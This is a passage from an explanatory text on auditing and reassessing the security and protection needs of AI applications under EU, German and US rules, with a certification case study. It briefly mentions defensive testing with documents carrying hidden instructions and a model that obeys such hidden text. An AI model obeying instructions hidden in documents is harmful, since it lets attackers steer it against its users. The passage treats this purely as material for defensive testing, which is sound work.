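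A provider that can't reasonably apply a technique may choose another if it justifies the choice in its documentation. This is sensible while the techniques are immature, but the result then depends on how critically somebody reads the justification.

The German standards body DIN (2026) published CEN's draft standard *prEN 18282* (2026) for comment on 15 May 2026 and accepted comments until 15 July. A standards catalogue lists the draft as not harmonised under the AI Act.

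The finished standard will gain legal effect only when the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal, not when it is published. A provider that follows a cited standard benefits from a *presumption of conformity*, which means that authorities assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. For prEN 18282, these are the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15(5). The presumption would not cover accuracy or the Article 9 process, and it would not show whether the trading model's owner could survive an attack. Providers may also meet the law in some other way, but they must then demonstrate full compliance themselves.

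### Two other EU laws that affect the assessment

The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for products with digital elements, such as connected devices and software that customers install. If a high-risk AI system is such a product and meets that law's essential requirements, it also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act, to the extent that the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers them. The European Union wrote this rule into the AI Act itself in 2026 to make it more visible. A manufacturer can therefore do one security assessment for both laws, but it has to include poisoning and manipulated inputs. A recruitment tool that exists only as an online service generally can't use this route.

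NIS2, a directive on the cybersecurity of important organisations, applies to an organisation whatever the risk class of its AI. It covers sectors such as energy and health. It also includes larger food wholesalers, so it probably covers the coffee wholesaler. These organisations must manage the security risks to the systems they use for their work, so the trading model needs a security assessment even though the AI Act doesn't require one. They must also consider the social and economic effects of an incident, which is another reason to add a row for outsiders to the damage table.

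German providers may deal with BSI, which developed the concept of protection needs. Under a bill that BSI's *Schriftliche Stellungnahme* (2026) supports, BSI would report suspected security failings in high-risk systems to the supervisory authorities and help write binding rules for testing these systems. Pötsch had earlier proposed adding four modules to IT-Grundschutz, on AI governance, data, models and platforms, so that organisations could use their existing security management to comply with Article 15.

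### The American rule for high-impact AI

In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget set duties for a similar class of AI systems in its memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025. It called an agency's AI "high-impact" if the output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal or other significant effect on, for example, people's rights, safety or access to public services. Agencies had a year to introduce minimum practices for such systems, including tests before use, an impact assessment, monitoring, human oversight and a way for people to appeal. They had to stop using a system that fell short, unless a senior official granted a waiver.

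These duties fall on the agency that uses the AI, whereas the EU puts most of them on the maker. The definition also covers effects on the government's own strategic assets, so unlike the AI Act's classes, it counts some damage to the organisation. But it only classifies a system as high-impact or not. The agency has to rate the same system separately under FIPS 199, where a high-impact tool that screens job applicants could still rate low for availability.

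## Auditing an assessment and repeating it after changes

The organisation that rates an application's protection needs usually also pays for the protection, which gives it a reason to rate them low. Customers and supervisors therefore need a way to check the rating. They also need to know how long it will remain valid, since a supplier can replace the model soon after the audit.

### Checking a rating from outside

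An auditor can't measure a protection need, because the damage hasn't happened. But the written reasons for the rating are mostly statements of fact, and the auditor can check those. For the benefits office, in the version where a clerk approves every draft, the checks might look like this:

| Rating | Reason on file | How an auditor can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality: high, not very high | The assistant can't read the 300 refugee files | Search the index and its backups for names from those files |
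| Integrity: normal | Clerks notice large-scale tampering within a day | Add wrong drafts to the clerks' work and count how many they report |
| Availability: normal | Clerks can work by hand for a week | Count the clerks, then switch the assistant off for a day |

Suppose the auditor finds 12 clerks where the assessment assumed 20. Working by hand, they complete 84 decisions a day instead of 140, so 580 applicants rather than 300 are waiting after five days. The office then has to justify its availability rating again or change it.

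Missing reasons are harder to find than false ones. To find the missing ones, the auditor can rate the application before reading the office's ratings, and can talk to people the assessor didn't interview.

To check controls, the auditor picks a high rating and traces it through the requirement and the control to the evidence. The auditor also works in the other direction, listing everything the assistant's account can do on the mail server and looking for each permission in the assessment. This reveals any permission that somebody added after the assessment.

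### Self-assessment, independent audit and technical testing

The benefits office limits each account to opening 40 files a day. There are three ways to check whether this limit protects anyone.

In a *self-assessment*, the office's own staff describe the limit and judge whether it is enough. They know the work best and are most likely to remember that some files name relatives abroad. But an outsider has to rely on what they say.

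In an *independent audit*, somebody with no stake in the result reads the documents, inspects the settings, interviews staff and examines a sample of records. This shows whether the office does what it has written down, but not necessarily whether that is the right thing to do. If the criterion only calls for "a limit on file access", a limit of 4,000 files would pass even if that is too high.

In a *technical test*, a tester tries to open a 41st file. If the file opens, the control has failed, regardless of how it is documented. If it doesn't open, the tester knows that this route was blocked on that day. The test can't show whether 40 is a sensible limit, or whether anyone will respond to the alert during the summer holidays.

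The public seems to trust independent testers of AI more than its manufacturers. In a survey by Germany's TÜV organisations, which test and certify technical products, 55 per cent trusted independent testers to examine AI reliably and 6 per cent trusted the manufacturers, according to *TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb* (manage it). The TÜV organisations sell such examinations, and the survey did not measure who finds more faults.

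### How an attestation under ISAE 3000 works

The benefits office can't inspect its hosting company's data centre, and the company doesn't want hundreds of customers inspecting it. Usually, one audit firm examines the company and writes a report for all its customers. ISAE 3000 is the international standard for such work when it concerns something other than past financial statements.

1. The company describes its service and states in writing that its controls meet a set of criteria. One of its statements might be that it deletes every request once it has delivered the answer.
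2. The audit firm confirms that it is independent and that the criteria are suitable, which includes being complete and clear enough for another auditor to reach a similar result.
3. The auditors decide which errors would matter to customers and plan their work around those.
4. They collect evidence by questioning staff, inspecting settings and repeating some of the checks themselves.
5. They write a report with a conclusion. If they find serious faults or can't get enough evidence, they qualify the conclusion or decline to give one.

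Customers should check an audit report's level of assurance and, for cloud services, its type. With *reasonable assurance*, the auditors state positively that the controls meet the criteria. With *limited assurance*, they do less work and state only that they found nothing to suggest otherwise. A *Type 1* report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on one date, and a *Type 2* report also covers whether they worked over a period, such as a year.

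Even reasonable assurance isn't certainty, because auditors work with samples. Suppose the deletion failed on 5 of 250 working days and the auditors check 25 days at random. The chance that they miss all five is

(225 · 224 · 223 · 222 · 221) / (250 · 249 · 248 · 247 · 246) ≈ 59 per cent.

The conclusion also covers only what the company described. If the description leaves out the server that stores error messages, the auditors may never check it, even if those messages contain passages from applicants' files. A customer should therefore read the description of the service before the conclusion.

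ISAE 3000 sets out how auditors should work but contains no criteria for AI, so these have to come from another source. Brown (2026) likewise argues in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* that the content is missing rather than the framework.

### Germany's catalogues for auditors

BSI published its first criteria for AI in 2021, in a catalogue for cloud services known as AIC4. It extends C5, BSI's general catalogue for cloud security. For example, C5 requires a provider to manage its risks systematically, and AIC4 adds that the provider must consider attacks specific to AI. A customer usually needs both the C5 and the AIC4 report. BSI's *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services* suggests using AIC4 if machine learning could affect the service's security, or if customers need to know how the provider uses machine learning.

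BSI warns that a service with a report isn't necessarily robust or reliable enough for the customer's purpose. The customer has to judge that and bears any remaining risk. The hosting company could have a flawless report and still be the wrong choice for files that could get someone arrested, because the auditors examined the company's controls and not the office's files. BSI doesn't choose the auditors or review their reports, so it won't catch a careless one. It advises customers to request new reports regularly, for example every year, and to analyse them thoroughly.

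AIC4 is now mainly of historical interest. BSI has decided not to update it while international work on test criteria continues. heise online's *BSI criteria catalog for cloud computing C5 requires more* reports that a 2026 version of C5 has replaced the one from 2020. Germany's digital health care system requires a Type 2 report under C5. Such examinations are extensive and expensive, which favours established companies.

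BSI concedes that it is unclear how far a model's robustness can be audited, so under AIC4 the provider mainly has to analyse the consequences of poor robustness, take measures and disclose their limits. While the AI Act was still a draft, BSI told the German parliament that suitable test criteria, methods and tools were missing. *AI Assessment in Practice* describes a certification scheme that researchers built from 38 standards, laws and guidance documents. It reports that regulations and standards don't make clear which methods to use, so the researchers identified 95 technical methods themselves.

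BSI's 2025 test criteria for AI in finance go further in this respect. According to *Test Criteria Catalogue for AI Systems in Finance*, a summary by the consultancy d-fine, there are almost 100 criteria in ten areas, including security, data quality and governance. Each criterion comes with evaluation requirements, suitable test methods, possible tools and references to existing rules. BSI's project team developed the criteria from real uses in the financial sector. An auditor at the insurer could use them almost directly, but one at the benefits office would have to check which of them assume a bank's circumstances.

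In July 2026, BSI published a draft of a broader scheme, the AI Audit and Assurance Assessment Architecture, or A5. It is meant for anyone who develops, operates or oversees AI systems. The first criteria form a baseline module that applies to any technology or use, according to usd's *A5* (2026). The audit method follows C5 and builds on ISAE 3000, so A5 reports should resemble C5 cloud reports and share their limits. BSI accepted comments until 31 August 2026 and may change the criteria afterwards, so a contract that requires A5 should name the version.

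Two other projects are at an early stage. The TÜV organisations plan to start regular operation of a joint certification programme in 2027, after trials with a software company, the police of Baden-Württemberg and a provider of care advice. *manage it* reports that the programme has three modules that customers can choose separately, and that the amount of evidence depends on the use and its risk. The second project, listed in DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 42007* (2026), is a draft international standard for organisations that design such programmes. The draft was open for comment until 3 November.

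Compact's *AI Assurance strategies for black box models* argues that auditors can already carry out a structured, risk-based audit without waiting for harmonised standards. That is convincing for controls such as access rights, which auditors have examined for decades, but less so for a model's resistance to manipulated inputs, where two auditors may choose different tests and reach different results.

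### What happened when researchers applied a catalogue

Few public accounts describe applying an assessment catalogue to a real system. The most detailed ones are about RIOT, an art installation in which a webcam films a viewer's face, a model guesses the viewer's emotion, and the plot of a film changes accordingly. *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2025) applies the Fraunhofer catalogue to RIOT.

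They rated two of the catalogue's six dimensions low (transparency, and safety and security) and the other four medium. They then examined only reliability and fairness to keep the work manageable. Reliability was good enough for the purpose, but the documentation was incomplete and there were no robustness tests. The application failed on fairness because the developers had defined neither metrics nor the groups to compare.

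The developers had left the project years before, and although one of them answered questions, nobody could fix anything. The researchers also had to guess which version of the model the artists had used and which emotions it had learned to recognise. Their result therefore rests partly on assumptions about the system, which would be unacceptable in a real audit.

Autischer and colleagues found the catalogue thorough and praised how it separates the model from the surrounding software. They also found it cumbersome and time-consuming, though they don't report how many hours it took. Some questions are nearly identical, there is little guidance on how to answer them, and the catalogue deals with documents and never directly with code. *From Skill Extraction to Multistakeholder Recommendation* (2026), a paper on job-matching software, draws similar lessons from earlier uses. It describes the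 process as heavy on documentation but good at exposing missing documents and unclear system boundaries.

Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) rebuilt the model for a second study, *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, so that they could test and improve it.

| Measure | Rebuilt original | Improved model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with four emotions | 53.9% | 68.2% |
| Average confidence | About 27% | 78.7% |
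| Entropy | 1.38 | 0.53 |

The tests revealed something that the accuracy figures in the old documentation had hidden. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probabilities p over the possible answers:

H = −Σ p ln p.

With four answers, entropy can't exceed ln 4, about 1.386, which it reaches when the model gives all four the same probability. The original model's entropy was almost at that maximum. Autischer and colleagues conclude that the model wasn't dependable.

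More exactly, the original model's confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy, since it was right about twice as often as its confidence suggested. The improved model may be overconfident, by about ten percentage points if the confidence and accuracy figures cover the same images. This would matter in the insurer's text recognition program, where an overconfident model would accept repair bills that an officer should check. An auditor should therefore compare confidence with accuracy instead of treating high confidence as a good sign.

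The improved model passed the assessment of reliability and fairness. Its accuracy exceeded the minimum of 60 per cent, and the researchers considered the largest gap between ethnic groups, 7.85 percentage points, acceptable. Accuracy was only 45.6 per cent for people aged 70 and over. The researchers accepted this because older people are not the installation's main audience, but added that other uses would require a better result.

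The same three people improved the system, applied the catalogue and judged the outcome. Autischer and colleagues point out that independent certification would provide additional validation, and that their result doesn't amount to conformity with the AI Act. Two of them work at the Austrian research centre Know Center, which now offers a voluntary certificate, described in its *TrustworthyAI Assessment Guideline 2026* (2026).

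Neither study examined security, for which the researchers had rated the protection need low because a malfunction couldn't injure anyone or cause significant financial damage. That reason covers only accidents. An auditor would ask what an attacker could do, for example with the live images from the webcam. The answer might still be "not much", but the assessment should record it. The studies show that a catalogue can lead to real improvements when the assessors can change the system, but not how well it finds weaknesses that an attacker could exploit.

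### Events that should reopen an assessment

Some changes to the application affect only the threat analysis or the tests and leave the damage rating valid. Repeating only the outdated part takes less work than repeating the whole assessment.

| Event | What to reopen | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier replaces the model | Tests and threat analysis; the damage rating usually stands | The new model obeys hidden text that the old one ignored |
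| Somebody connects a tool | Integrity rating | The benefits assistant may now send letters |
| Somebody connects a data source | Confidentiality rating | The office adds the refugee files to the index |
| The user group grows | All three ratings | Five neighbouring towns join, and one outage stops payments in all of them |
| Researchers publish a new attack | Threat analysis, and the rating if the attack reveals a new kind of damage | An office had rated its search vectors normal because it thought nobody could read them |
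| A substitute disappears | Availability rating, and integrity if people were checking the work | The office reassigns the clerks who could work by hand |

A growing user group can also change who bears the damage. If a care home bought the RIOT model to detect residents' distress, most of its users would belong to the age group for which the model works worst.

Somebody has to notice the changes that call for a new assessment. The supplier may replace a hosted model without any visible sign, so the contract should require advance notice or let the customer stay on a fixed version for a while. For changes inside the organisation, whoever requests one can answer four questions: Can the application read anything new? Can it do anything new? Does it affect new people? Does anyone stop checking or replacing its work? If all the answers are no, repeating the tests is enough.

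Because small changes can add up, the organisation should also repeat the whole assessment at fixed intervals, even if no single change required it.

### Whether a yearly audit is enough

Suppose significant changes to an application arrive at random, on average once a month. The chance that an audit report still describes the current version t months later is

e⁻ᵗ,

which is 37 per cent after one month and 5 per cent after three. For most of the year, then, the customer is reading about a system that no longer exists. Twelve full audits a year would solve this, but hardly anyone could pay for them.

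The calculation holds for an audit of the model but undervalues an audit of how the company handles changes. If the hosting company tests every new model before release and has a second person approve it, that procedure may stay the same through twelve models. A yearly Type 2 audit suits such a procedure well, because the auditors can pick several of the year's changes and check whether the staff followed it each time.

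For the model itself, the organisation needs evidence that it can renew with every change. The benefits office already has 50 test documents with hidden text, which it can run through each new version. If a version fails on 5 per cent of such documents, the chance that at least one of the 50 reveals it is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92 per cent.

The office can collect other evidence daily. A program can compare the assistant's permissions with the approved list every night, and the office can record how often clerks overrule the assistant's drafts.

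Some of this evidence can come from ordinary development work. *Trustworthy AI Operations* (Fink, Helmer and colleagues, 2026) adds documents such as data sheets, a catalogue of metrics and *decision records* to the usual process for building and running machine-learning systems, using the IT company BITMARCK as a case. A decision record for the benefits office might state who set the limit of 40 files, when and why, so that an auditor needn't reconstruct it a year later. Autischer and colleagues report that documentation arose naturally when they followed the catalogue during development. heise online notes that BSI's plan to publish C5 in a machine-readable format could also make checks easier to automate.

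Continuous evidence has weaknesses of its own. The owner chooses the tests, runs them and can stop publishing the results when they get worse. Developers who see the same 50 documents every month will adjust the system until it passes the tests on those 50, perhaps without meaning to. Automatic tests cover only attacks that somebody has already thought of. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* tell auditors to use their own judgement and adapt their procedures because the technology and the rules change quickly.

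It is better to combine the office's own tests with checks by an outsider. The office runs its tests after every change and keeps all the results, including the failures. Once a year, an outsider checks that no results are missing, tries attacks published since the last visit, and brings test documents the developers have never seen. If the system does much worse on the new documents than on the old ones, the office's own results made it look more secure than it is. For an application with normal protection needs, a colleague from another department could do the yearly check in a day or two. Where a leak could lead to someone's death, the organisation should also bring in an outsider before any change that gives the application new data or permissions.
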